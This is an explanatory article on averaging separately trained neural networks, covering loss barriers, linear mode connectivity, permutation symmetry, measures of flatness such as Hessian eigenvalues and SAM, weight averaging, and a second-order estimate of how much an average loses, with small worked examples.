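# Loss-landscape flatness and the averaging of separately trained neural networks

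## What does it mean to average two networks, and when does it work?

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a small random batch of examples at each step, computes the direction in which the loss on that batch falls fastest, and moves the weights a little that way. Training the same design twice on the same data from different random starting weights usually produces two networks of about equal accuracy whose weights look unrelated.

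Model merging is the attempt to combine separately trained networks into one by arithmetic on their weights. In the simplest version, each weight in the merged network is the mean of the corresponding weights in the original networks. Averaging the outputs of several networks (an ensemble) often works better than using any one of them, but running ten networks takes ten times as much computation as running one, whereas a merged network is no bigger than one of the originals. Some pairs of networks produce an average that performs as well as either original or slightly better, while other pairs produce one that does no better than random guessing. A popular explanation for the difference is the shape of the loss around the two networks, particularly how flat it is.

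### The loss landscape and the loss barrier

A network's weights, listed in a fixed order, form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. ResNet-20, a small image classifier used in many merging experiments, has about 274,000 weights, so its space has about 274,000 dimensions. Every point in that space is a network, and every network has a loss. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the weights, with height representing loss. A minimum is a point from which no small move lowers the loss. Training ends close to a minimum, or at least at a point where the loss is low.

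The word "basin" often just means the region of low loss that usually surrounds a minimum. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang use a stricter definition: for most pairs of points in a basin, the straight line between them must also lie in the basin. They require straight lines because earlier work had found that a curved path of low loss joins practically any two solutions, so a definition that allowed curves would put almost every trained network in the same basin. The average of two networks lies on the straight line between them, so a curved path of low loss does not imply that the average has low loss.

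Let a and b be the weight vectors of networks A and B. The line between them consists of the mixes λa + (1 − λ)b, where λ runs from 0 (pure B) to 1 (pure A), and the plain average sits at λ = ½. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss L on this line exceeds the same mix of the parents' own losses:

barrier(a, b) = max over λ in [0, 1] of { L(λa + (1 − λ)b) − [λL(a) + (1 − λ)L(b)] }

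If A has a loss of 0.2, B has 0.4 and their average has 1.5, the barrier is at least 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2. This subtracts the mean of the two losses, as *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) does. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) subtracts the larger loss instead, which gives 1.1 at the midpoint here. The two definitions agree when A and B have equal loss. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) notes that the peak tends to lie near the midpoint, so the barrier is roughly the extra loss from taking the plain average.

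Two networks have linear mode connectivity when the barrier between them is close to zero ("mode" here means a minimum). Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They used classification error instead of loss, and treated a rise of up to 2 percentage points above the two networks' mean error as noise.

### One function, many weight vectors

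Averaging two networks may cause trouble however well each has learned, because the hidden neurons of a layer have no natural order. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function to it, and passes the result through its outgoing weights to the next layer, which adds up what it receives. Swapping two neurons together with their incoming and outgoing weights therefore leaves every output of the network unchanged, a property called permutation symmetry. In matrix form, if W and c are the incoming weights and offsets of a layer, V the weights of the next layer and P a matrix that reorders the neurons, then replacing W, c and V by PW, Pc and VPᵀ leaves the function unchanged, because PᵀP is the identity and each neuron applies its function separately.

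A network can have far more equivalent orderings than the observable universe has atoms (about 10^82). Ainsworth and colleagues put the number at 10^3498 for a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons, and at 10^55109 for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network.

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show what this does to averaging. Let relu(z) equal z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Network A has input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1), so it computes

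relu(x) − relu(−x) = x.

Network B is A with its two neurons swapped, so its input weights are (−1, 1) and its output weights are (−1, 1). Like A, it outputs exactly x. Averaging the two networks makes every weight zero, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

At mixing weight λ, the input and output weights are both (2λ − 1) times those of A, so the output is (2λ − 1)²x. The network returns 0.64x a tenth of the way from A to B, 0.25x a quarter of the way, and zero halfway. If the loss is the squared error, the barrier equals the average of x², the loss of a network that always outputs zero.

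Real networks behave similarly. According to Sharma, Kwok and Denton (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, the line between two reordered copies of one trained network tends to cross a high loss barrier. Nothing makes two separately trained networks put the neuron for a given feature in the same position. Some of the damage from averaging could therefore come from differences in neuron order, which alignment methods try to remove by reordering one network's neurons before merging.

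### Shared starts and separate starts

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) wanted to train one model across many phones without collecting the data. In a simple early experiment in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, they trained two small digit classifiers, each on its own sample of 600 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and averaged them. The average was much worse than either network when the two started from different random weights, but when they started from the same random weights, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than the better of the two.

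Frankle and colleagues found that, for larger networks, starting from identical weights is not enough to make averaging work. They made two copies of one randomly initialised network and trained each with the images in a different random order and with different random distortions. They then measured the error at 30 points on the line between the two sets of trained weights. For every network except a small digit classifier, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing.

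They next trained one network for a varying number of steps before splitting it into two copies, then finished training each copy with its own random data order. Later splits gave lower barriers, and in every network they tried, the barrier disappeared for splits made well before the end of training.

| Network and data | Copies split before any training | Point from which split copies stay connected (test error) |
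|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST digits | error rises by less than 1 point | from the start |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 small photos | random guessing | 3% of training |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 small photos | random guessing | 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photos | random guessing | 20% of training |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet photos | random guessing | 16% of training |

When Frankle and colleagues gave copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run after the split, the curves did not change, so having less time to diverge does not by itself explain their success with late splits. The results in the table use test error and are weaker on the training data, where ResNet-50 connects only with later splits than the table shows and Inception-v3 does not connect at any of the splitting points they tried.

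The second founding experiment concerns pretraining, where a network learns one large task and then continues training on a smaller one (fine-tuning). Neyshabur and colleagues used ResNet-50 and four target datasets of 50,000 training images each: chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick hand drawings. For each dataset, they compared pairs of networks fine-tuned from one ImageNet model with pairs trained from random weights. They found essentially no barrier between the fine-tuned pairs, and some points on the line between two such networks did slightly better than either network. For the photographs, test error in the region around a fine-tuned pair averaged 21% and typically varied by only 0.4 percentage points. The pairs trained from scratch had clear barriers between them. Starting both networks from the same random weights made these barriers only slightly smaller, which agrees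 with Frankle and colleagues.

They also measured the distance between the networks in each pair, and distance alone doesn't explain the contrast between from-scratch and fine-tuned pairs. On the photographs, the from-scratch pairs were about four times as far apart as the fine-tuned pairs (815 against 193). On the X-rays they were only just over a quarter farther apart (255 against 200), yet still only the from-scratch pairs had a clear barrier. Something about the loss landscape between the networks, or about how their neurons correspond, must also matter.

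In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed the randomness from training. They trained two copies of ResNet-20 on the same images in the same order, and the only difference was a small change to the weights of one copy. At the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier. The same changes had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through. Reordering the neurons with a standard matching method did not lower these barriers at all, which suggests that the copies had learned to compute different things, rather than the same things with their neurons in a different order. A better matching method might still find an ordering that helps, but mismatched neuron order is probably not the only cause of barriers.

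Pretrained starting points were far more stable in their experiments, but more pretraining was not always better. In a family of BERT models, the checkpoint with the longest pretraining gave the largest barriers after fine-tuning on two of the language tasks they tried.

Averaging networks fine-tuned from a shared pretrained model works well enough to be useful. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a large image model many times with different settings and averaged a selection of the results. The average reached 90.94% accuracy on ImageNet, against 90.78% for the best single model, and took no more compute to run. Averaging all 72 versions of a smaller model gave 79.97%, below the best single version (80.38%), while adding versions one at a time and keeping only those that helped gave 81.03%. A shared start makes a good average likely but does not guarantee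 one. Wortsman and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning with a high learning rate (large steps) can carry a model into a different basin.

Large models that share only their design are at the other extreme. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, directly averaged publicly available transformers that had been trained separately. The barrier was 6.47 for ViT-L, a large image classifier, and 4.60 for Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights. A classifier that gives all 1,000 ImageNet categories the same probability has a loss of ln 1000, or about 6.9, so the direct average of two good image models performs roughly as badly as uniform guessing.

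Separately trained networks can sometimes be averaged successfully. Averaging failed for the small digit classifiers of 2016, but *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that making networks wider steadily improves their direct average until it performs as well as the originals, with no reordering of neurons.

### Where flatness comes in

A solution is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it, like the floor of a broad valley. Averaging networks A and B moves the weights halfway along the straight line from A to B. If the loss stays low that far, the average is a good network. A real loss landscape has hundreds of thousands of directions or more, and a solution can be flat in most of them and steep in a few, so there are several competing ways to measure flatness.

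The idea that basin width decides which averages work dates back to at least 2018. *Efficient Decentralized Deep Learning by Dynamic Model Averaging* (2018) describes an MNIST experiment in which each network started from the same weights plus random noise. With enough noise, averaging failed, and the paper's explanation is that the networks had ended up too far apart for the size of the bowl-shaped region around a minimum. Song and Zheng give the current version of the idea in their survey: wide, flat basins leave room to move the weights without losing performance, so networks in flat regions are more likely to have a good average.

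The experiments on networks with a shared starting point fit this account but do not test it. Neyshabur and colleagues saw no barrier between the fine-tuned networks and concluded that pretraining leads to a flat basin. But the absence of a barrier is itself flatness along the line between the networks. To show that flatness explains the result, someone has to measure it separately, for instance at the two parent networks before averaging them, and show that it predicts the barrier.

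In the two-neuron example, the loss landscapes around networks A and B are identical apart from the labels on the axes, so any measure of flatness that ignores the order of the weights must give both networks the same value. Yet averaging A with B destroys the function, while averaging them after swapping B's neurons back preserves it. Flatness at the two endpoints is the same in both cases, so it cannot by itself determine which averages work. Experiments can still test the narrower question of whether flatness explains which averages keep a low loss once the two networks' neurons correspond, through a shared start or deliberate matching.

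## How is flatness measured, and do flat minima generalise better?

To test whether flatness explains which averages work, researchers need to measure the flatness of each network. Most measures come from an older debate about whether networks in flat regions generalise better, that is, make fewer errors on data outside the training set. Researchers in that debate also found a flaw in the simplest measures that matters for merging, because merging works directly on the weights.

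### Measures of flatness

At a minimum the gradient (the vector of first derivatives of the loss) is zero. For a small move d away from the minimum w, the change in loss therefore depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives:

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + ½ dᵀHd

H has as many eigenvalues as the network has weights, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one direction in weight space. A step of length r in a direction with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by ½λr². There are several ways to reduce these eigenvalues to one number.

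| Measure of sharpness | What it computes | Approximate value close to a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | curvature in the steepest direction | λmax |
| Hessian trace | sum of the curvatures in all directions | tr(H) |
| Worst loss within a radius | largest rise in loss for any move of length up to ρ | ½ρ²λmax |
| Average loss under noise | mean rise in loss after adding random noise of size σ to every weight | ½σ² tr(H) |
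| Scale-corrected sharpness | worst or average rise when each weight moves in proportion to its own size | as above, with each entry Hᵢⱼ multiplied by \|wᵢ\|\|wⱼ\| |

These measures can rank networks differently. Suppose networks C and D each have 1,000 weights. C has a curvature of 100 in one direction and zero in all the others, while D has a curvature of 1 in every direction. C is 100 times sharper than D by the largest eigenvalue, but D is ten times sharper than C by the trace.

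The last column of the table holds only for small ρ and σ. With a larger radius, the measure depends on features of the landscape that the Hessian at w doesn't capture. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, add that when training stops short of a minimum, the worst-case measure reflects mainly the slope of the loss and little of its curvature.

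### Why flatness might help on new data

The training loss is computed on a limited sample, so the loss on new data forms a slightly different landscape. If the new landscape is roughly the old one shifted sideways, a network at the bottom of a narrow valley ends up partway up its wall, where the loss is higher, while the loss of a network in a wide valley barely changes.

A more formal argument uses the minimum description length principle, which favours models that take fewer bits to write down. Rounding a weight by δ in a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by ½λδ². If the acceptable rise is t, the rounding error can be as large as √(2t/λ). Cutting the curvature to a quarter doubles the allowed error and saves one bit for the weight. A flat minimum therefore has a shorter description, and on this principle it should generalise better. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic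 Parameter Estimation* (Takeishi, 2026) reports that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, two early proponents of the argument, also wanted a minimum to be equally flat for each weight.

PAC-Bayes theory ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") reaches a similar conclusion by bounding the loss on new data. It uses two probability distributions over weights, the first chosen before seeing the training data and the second spread around the trained weights. With high probability, a network drawn at random from the second distribution has an expected loss on new data no higher than its expected training loss plus a penalty that grows with the divergence between the two distributions. If both are Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the first is centred on zero, that divergence is ‖w‖²/(2σ²), where ‖w‖ is the length of the trained weight vector. A flat minimum allows a larger σ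 without much increase in training loss, and a larger σ reduces the penalty.

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, derive a version with the worst loss within a radius:

loss on new data ≤ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) + h(‖w‖²/ρ²)

Here L is the training loss and h is an increasing function. The bound is only an upper limit and can be very loose. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, note that almost all existing bounds are vacuous for current deep networks, so a proof alone doesn't show that flatness causes good generalisation. Classical bounds on error also rise as a network gains weights, yet Jiang and colleagues found that networks with more weights tended to generalise better.

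### How sharpness-aware minimisation works

Foret and colleagues turned their bound into a training method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Instead of minimising the loss at w, SAM minimises the worst loss within distance ρ of w. Finding the true worst point would take a search at every step, so SAM estimates it from the slope. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw a small batch of training examples and compute the gradient g of its loss at the current weights w.
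2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to the point w + ρg/‖g‖. If the loss were a straight slope, this would be the worst point within the radius.
3. Compute a new gradient g′ at that point, on the same batch.
4. Return to w and take an ordinary training step with the new gradient: w becomes w − ηg′, where η is the learning rate.

For a small radius ρ, g′ is approximately g + ρHg/‖g‖, which is the gradient of the sum of the loss and ρ‖g‖. SAM therefore descends the loss and its steepness together. Take the loss ½(10x² + y²) at the point x = 0.1, y = 1, where the gradient is (1, 1). With ρ = 0.1, the uphill step ends at about (0.17, 1.07), where the gradient is about (1.71, 1.07). The gradient has grown by 71% in the x direction, where the curvature is high, and by only 7% in the y direction.

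SAM needs two gradient computations per update, so Foret and colleagues let the ordinary runs train for twice as long. SAM still gave lower test error in nearly every comparison. It cut the error of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%, and that of ResNet-152 on ImageNet from 20.3% to 18.4%. When they randomly changed 40% of the training labels, a small residual network reached 93.4% accuracy on clean test images with SAM and 68.8% without it. SAM's solutions were also flatter. In one network, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it.

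It is less clear that flatness causes the gain. SAM works best when it computes a separate uphill move for each small group of examples, whereas the bound concerns the loss on the whole training set. *FAM* (Adilova, Abourayya and colleagues, 2023) cites later work suggesting that PAC-Bayes flatness may not explain SAM's success. The direction of the weight perturbation also matters. Zhao and Zhang (2022), in *Neighborhood Region Smoothing Regularization for Finding Flat Minima In Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on the loss at randomly perturbed weights, without searching for a direction that raises the loss, and saw almost no gain. A ResNet-18 reached 94.90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the random perturbations and 94.88% without them.

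### The evidence for flat minima

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) called a minimum flat if it belongs to a large, connected set of weights over which the error barely changes. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) interprets this flatness as the volume of the region around a minimum in which the loss stays within a fixed margin. In work going back to 1994, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained networks by looking for the largest box around the weights in which the loss stayed low. Adilova and colleagues report that this produced better networks, but the method is impractical for today's much larger ones.

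*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) revived interest in flat minima. Engineers wanted large batches because many processors can share the work, but large batches tended to produce networks that did worse on new data. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks five times at each of two batch sizes, 256 examples and a tenth of the training set, until the loss stopped improving. Training accuracy was above 98% in every run. They then measured the largest rise in loss when each weight could move by up to 0.001 × (its absolute value + 1), and expressed the rise as a percentage of one plus the original loss.

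| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
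| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

The large-batch solution was sharper and less accurate on new data in all six cases. Keskar and colleagues suggested that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of narrow minima. But larger increases in sharpness didn't always come with larger drops in accuracy. On MNIST, large batches made the solution more than 160 times sharper and lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. For the shallow CIFAR-100 network, they made it about nine times sharper and lowered accuracy by three points. The loss around the large-batch solutions also rose steeply in only around 5% of directions, so they resembled network C more than network D.

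Batch size changes other things besides flatness. Small-batch training also moves the weights farther from their starting point, as *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) notes in its summary of Keskar's findings. At a fixed number of passes through the data, large batches also mean fewer updates. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes a later finding that the accuracy gap comes from the smaller number of updates and disappears once that number is adjusted. It also reports that, with suitable learning rates, batches of up to 8,192 images cause no loss of accuracy on ImageNet.

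Jiang and colleagues ran a much broader test, training 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to cover every combination of seven training and design choices with three options each. They aimed to train all the networks to the same training loss, then checked how well about 40 measures ranked them by generalisation gap, the difference between test error and training error. With repeated runs and a second dataset, made up of house-number images, they trained more than 10,000 networks in total.

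Measures of sharpness did best overall. The most successful one measured how far all the weights could move in the worst direction, each in proportion to its size, before the training error passed 10%. Its rank correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.48, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance, which means it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly. A similar measure without the proportional scaling scored 0.40, and the length of the weight vector scored 0.07. For comparison, ranking by the true gap with random errors of about two percentage points would score 0.71.

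A correlation like this can arise because one setting, such as the learning rate, changes both sharpness and generalisation. Jiang and colleagues therefore checked how much information sharpness added when they already knew any two of the settings. In the least favourable case, their best sharpness measure accounted for about 5% of the remaining uncertainty about which of two networks had the larger generalisation gap, compared with less than 4% for the norm-based measures they highlighted. Sharpness was the most promising candidate, but it left most of the variation unexplained.

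### Averaging along one training run

Averaging can itself lead to flatter solutions when all the weights come from a single run. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, introduced stochastic weight averaging (SWA). They start from a network that has completed all or most of its normal training and continue with a learning rate high enough to keep the weights moving. After each pass through the data, or at the low point of each learning-rate cycle, they add the current weights w to a running average:

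w_SWA ← (n·w_SWA + w)/(n + 1)

where n is the number of networks already in the average. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals using means and variances recorded during training. The averaged network has no such record of its own, so a final pass through the data computes one.

Ten extra passes through ImageNet with stochastic weight averaging (SWA) improved the accuracy of ResNet-50 by 0.8 percentage points, and the gain on CIFAR-100 was more than 1.3 points for several networks. Izmailov and colleagues also moved away from the SWA solution and an ordinary SGD solution in ten random directions, and had to go much farther from the SWA solution to raise the error by the same amount. They suggest that SGD travels around the edge of a wide region of good weights and that the average falls nearer the middle. The SWA solution had a slightly higher training loss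 than the SGD solution, but its test error was about 1.5 points lower.

Noise reduction could also explain the gain. If each saved set of weights is the same minimum plus independent noise, averaging n of them divides the expected squared distance from the minimum by n. The loss then falls even if the curvature is the same everywhere. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) similarly suggests that averaging reduces noise and may act as a substitute for lowering the learning rate. Noise reduction does not obviously explain a lower test error at a slightly higher training loss, though, and the idea of a wide region fits that result better. However, Izmailov and colleagues mention Entropy-SGD, a method that seeks wide valleys. It found wider solutions than ordinary training, but they generalised about equally well.

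SWA stays in the basin that SGD had already reached. Its success therefore shows that averaging works inside a basin, but provides little evidence about merging networks trained from separate starts.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues showed that common measures of flatness can change by any factor while the network's function stays the same. Their argument uses the fact that relu(az) = a·relu(z) for any positive a. Multiplying a hidden layer's incoming weights by a and dividing its outgoing weights by a therefore leaves every output unchanged.

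The smallest example has one hidden neuron, with an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight s. If the input is 1 and the correct output is 1, the squared error is

(s·a − 1)²

The loss is zero whenever s = 1/a, and all these solutions compute the same function, so they make identical predictions on any data. But the curvature of the loss in the direction of the output weight s is 2a², which is 2 for the network with a = 1 and s = 1, and 200 for the network with a = 10 and s = 0.1. Adding 0.1 to s raises the loss to 0.01 in the first network and to 1 in the second.

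The same thing happens in larger networks. Rescaling multiplies the curvature within the outgoing layer by a² and divides the curvature within the incoming layer by a², so a suitable a makes the largest eigenvalue and the trace arbitrarily large. Rescaling can also make the worst loss within a radius at least as high as the loss of a network that gives the same output for every input, because shrinking the incoming weights far enough brings a network whose incoming weights are all zero inside the radius. Under the volume measure, all minima count as equally flat because the low-loss region around each one has infinite volume.

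So for any network that generalises well, there is another that generalises equally well but is arbitrarily sharp. Flatness and generalisation may still be correlated among the networks that ordinary training finds, and Dinh and colleagues accept that earlier studies had observed such a correlation. But a raw comparison of two networks' sharpness can reflect the scale of their weights as much as what they have learned.

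### Scale-corrected measures and modern networks

One reply is to measure each weight's movement relative to its size. In the example, this multiplies the curvature in s by s², giving 2 for both networks (2 × 1² and 200 × 0.1²). Adaptive sharpness, the scale-corrected measure in the table above, uses this idea. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that it also corrects for the main rescalings in residual networks and, approximately, in transformers. But once a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its final outputs still pushes both the loss and the sharpness towards zero, so they also tested a version that first normalises the outputs.

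Another reply is relative flatness, a measure from a 2021 paper by Henning Petzka and colleagues. Despite its name, a larger value means a sharper solution. It looks at one layer, usually the last one before the output. As Adilova and colleagues give it, the formula is

κ = sum over all pairs s, s′ of ⟨w_s, w_s′⟩ · tr(H_s,s′)

Here w_s is the vector of weights from the chosen layer into neuron s of the next layer, ⟨w_s, w_s′⟩ is the dot product of two such vectors, and H_s,s′ is the part of the Hessian for those two sets of weights. An approximation that takes less computation is ‖w‖² tr(H) for the whole layer. Unlike adaptive sharpness, relative flatness has a theorem connecting it to the generalisation gap. The theorem requires that the training data represent the wider population, that the network be at a local minimum, and that small changes in the layer's signals not change the correct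 label. Adilova and colleagues added κ to the training loss and report better generalisation on several tasks.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on more modern networks. They checked whether sharpness correlated strongly with test error, or whether the flattest models at least generalised well.

- For 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was close to zero or negative. Without output normalisation, the flattest models tended to have the highest error.
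- They also tested 71 models that Wortsman and colleagues had fine-tuned from CLIP, a large pretrained image model, together with the base model. Sharpness did not identify the best models on ImageNet, and on altered versions of ImageNet the flatter models did consistently worse.
- For 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04. The copies differed enormously on some unusual test sentences, with accuracies between 5% and 55% on one type.

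The CLIP result is plausibly due to the learning rate. High learning rates tend to produce flatter solutions, but in fine-tuning they also damage useful features from pretraining. Sharpness would then track the learning rate, and a high learning rate can help or hurt generalisation depending on the setting.

They also trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, in conditions close to those where sharpness had looked promising. Among residual networks with the same data augmentation, flatter ones generalised better. Across all the residual networks, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalised the outputs. For the transformers it was as low as −0.68. None of the twelve definitions of sharpness they tried supported the general claim that flatter networks generalise better.

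As of that 2023 study, flatness at a single solution predicted generalisation usefully in some narrow settings but poorly across modern networks. SAM can still improve a network, but this doesn't show that flatter minima generalise better as a rule. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) comes with public code for measuring the volume of minima. Takeishi uses SAM to estimate the physical constants in models that combine scientific equations with a neural network, and warns that flatness does not, in general, guarantee a correct estimate.

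### Flat around one solution, flat between two

A network can generalise poorly and still average well with another, so the weak link between flatness and generalisation doesn't settle whether flatness matters for merging. A more basic limitation for merging is that each flatness measure describes the surroundings of only one solution. In the one-neuron example, both networks have zero loss and the same scale-corrected sharpness, but their average has a = 5.5 and s = 0.55, so it outputs about 3.0 instead of 1 and has a loss of about 4.1.

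Kaddour, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, found a similar gap in trained networks. They started ordinary training, SWA and SAM from the same initial weights on an image task and a code summarisation task. SAM's solutions were flatter than SWA's by the largest Hessian eigenvalue. Yet the line from the ordinary solution to the SWA solution crossed no barrier, while the line to the SAM solution crossed a high one.

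Distance helps to explain this. Foret and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with a SAM radius of 0.05. In Neyshabur and colleagues' photograph experiments, which also used ResNet-50, the average of two networks lay about 97 units from each of them when both were fine-tuned from a shared model, and about 408 units away when both were trained from scratch. The region within 0.05 of each network covers almost none of the line between them, so low loss there does not establish low loss along the rest of the line.

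## Why would curvature decide how much an average loses?

The main argument for why the parents' flatness should affect an average far from both uses a Taylor expansion. This approximates the loss with a parabola that matches its slope and curvature at one point. If the parabolas around both parents stay accurate as far as the midpoint, the parents' curvature and the distance between them are enough to predict how much higher the loss is at the average than at the parents.

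### The second-order estimate

Let a and b be the weight vectors of networks A and B, β the distance between them, and μ the unit vector pointing from a to b. The curvature of the loss along this direction is μᵀHμ, where H is the Hessian. Its value is c_A at network A and c_B at network B.

The midpoint m lies β/2 from each network. If both networks are at minima, their gradients are zero, and expanding the loss around each of them gives two estimates for the same point:

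L(m) ≈ L(a) + ½(β/2)²c_A

L(m) ≈ L(b) + ½(β/2)²c_B

Taking the mean of these estimates and subtracting the parents' mean loss leaves the predicted rise:

L(m) − ½[L(a) + L(b)] ≈ (β²/8) × ½(c_A + c_B)

At a distance of 2, a mean curvature of 0.1 gives a predicted rise in loss of 0.05, and a mean curvature of 4 gives a predicted rise of 2. A classifier that guesses uniformly among ten categories has a loss of about 2.3, so a rise of 0.05 is nearly harmless, while a rise of 2 would bring a good network's loss most of the way to that of guessing.

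*Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (Singh, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) derives this kind of estimate for every point on the line. When the two curvatures are equal, the predicted rise is greatest at the midpoint, which is where barriers usually peak in practice. Unequal curvatures move the peak, but even if c_B is zero, the highest predicted rise is only 19% above the one at the midpoint.

Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, give a more general form that keeps the gradients. In the notation used here, their Theorem 3.1 is

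barrier(a, b) = max over λ of λ(1 − λ){ βμᵀ[∇L(a) − ∇L(b)] + ½β²μᵀ[(1 − λ)H_A + λH_B]μ } + O(β³)

Here λ is the share of A in the mix, ∇L is the gradient, H_A and H_B are the Hessians at the two networks, and b is B's weight vector after any reordering of its neurons. O(β³) is an error that shrinks as the cube of the distance. Setting the gradients to zero and λ to ½ gives the simpler formula again.

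### Distance and direction

In this formula, doubling the distance quadruples the predicted rise if the curvature along the line stays the same, and cutting the curvature to a quarter cancels that increase. In Neyshabur and colleagues' experiments, the difference in distance alone would make the rise for from-scratch pairs about 18 times that for fine-tuned pairs on the photographs, but only 1.6 times on the X-rays. Differences in curvature along the line would have to explain the rest of the contrast on the X-rays.

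The trade-off also applies within a network. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) considers a layer with very high curvature that post-training has hardly changed, and another with moderate curvature that post-training has changed a lot. If the curvatures are 100 and 1, and the weights move by 0.01 and 1, the expansion gives a rise in loss of 0.005 from the sharp layer and 0.5 from the flatter one. Ranking the layers by Hessian trace alone would put them in the wrong order.

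The formula uses only the curvature along the line between the two parents. In the previous section, network C had a curvature of 100 in one of its 1,000 directions and zero in the rest, while network D had a curvature of 1 in all of them. The expected curvature in a random direction is the trace of the Hessian divided by the number of weights, which is 0.1 for C and 1 for D. If both parents have C's Hessian and are 2 apart, the predicted rise in loss averages 0.05 when they differ in a random direction, but it is 50 when they differ along the steep one. If they have D's Hessian and are the same distance apart, the predicted rise is 0.5 in any direction.

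Moving a real network's weights also has very different effects in different directions. Kiss and colleagues took ResNet-20s of 16 times the usual width, matched them in pairs, and moved one member of each pair towards a random point as far away as its partner. Accuracy hardly changed along that line, whereas it dropped around the midpoint of the line to the partner. But when they made the random line five times as long, accuracy held steady for a short stretch and then fell sharply.

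In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) searched for directions in which a network's weights can move a long way without changing its outputs on a dataset. In small networks trained on MNIST, such directions made up between 16% and 64% of the dimensions of the second and third hidden layers late in training, counting changes to one layer at a time. This count assumes that no neuron switches on or off for any of the images. In one example, the network could move about 300 times as far along these directions as along generic ones before its outputs changed noticeably. So a trained network can have a lot of flat space around it, but a second network need not lie in that space.

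For the same reason, keeping two updates at right angles doesn't guarantee that they won't interfere. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (Moayedikia, 2026) considers two networks fine-tuned from one base model and merged by adding both updates to the base. Suppose the loss on the first task has a curvature of 0.1 along one weight and 10 along another, and the first network's update lies along the flatter weight. Adding a second update of length 1 in the same direction raises the first task's loss by 0.05, while adding one of the same length at right angles raises it by 5.

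Reordering B's neurons changes both β and μ, so matching can lower the predicted barrier without making either network any flatter.

### Trying the estimate on two neurons

The two-neuron network whose swapped copies average to zero is simple enough to check the formula by hand. The following is an original calculation, not a published result. Let the inputs be x = 1 and x = −1, and let t run from 1 at network A to −1 at its swapped copy. The network in between outputs t²x, so with squared error the loss along the line is

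(t² − 1)²

The second derivative is 12t² − 4, which equals 8 at both ends. The networks are 2 apart in t, so the formula predicts a rise of (2²/8) × 8 = 4. The true rise is 1, the loss at t = 0. (Measured in the four actual weights, the distance is 4 and the curvature is 2, which gives the same prediction.)

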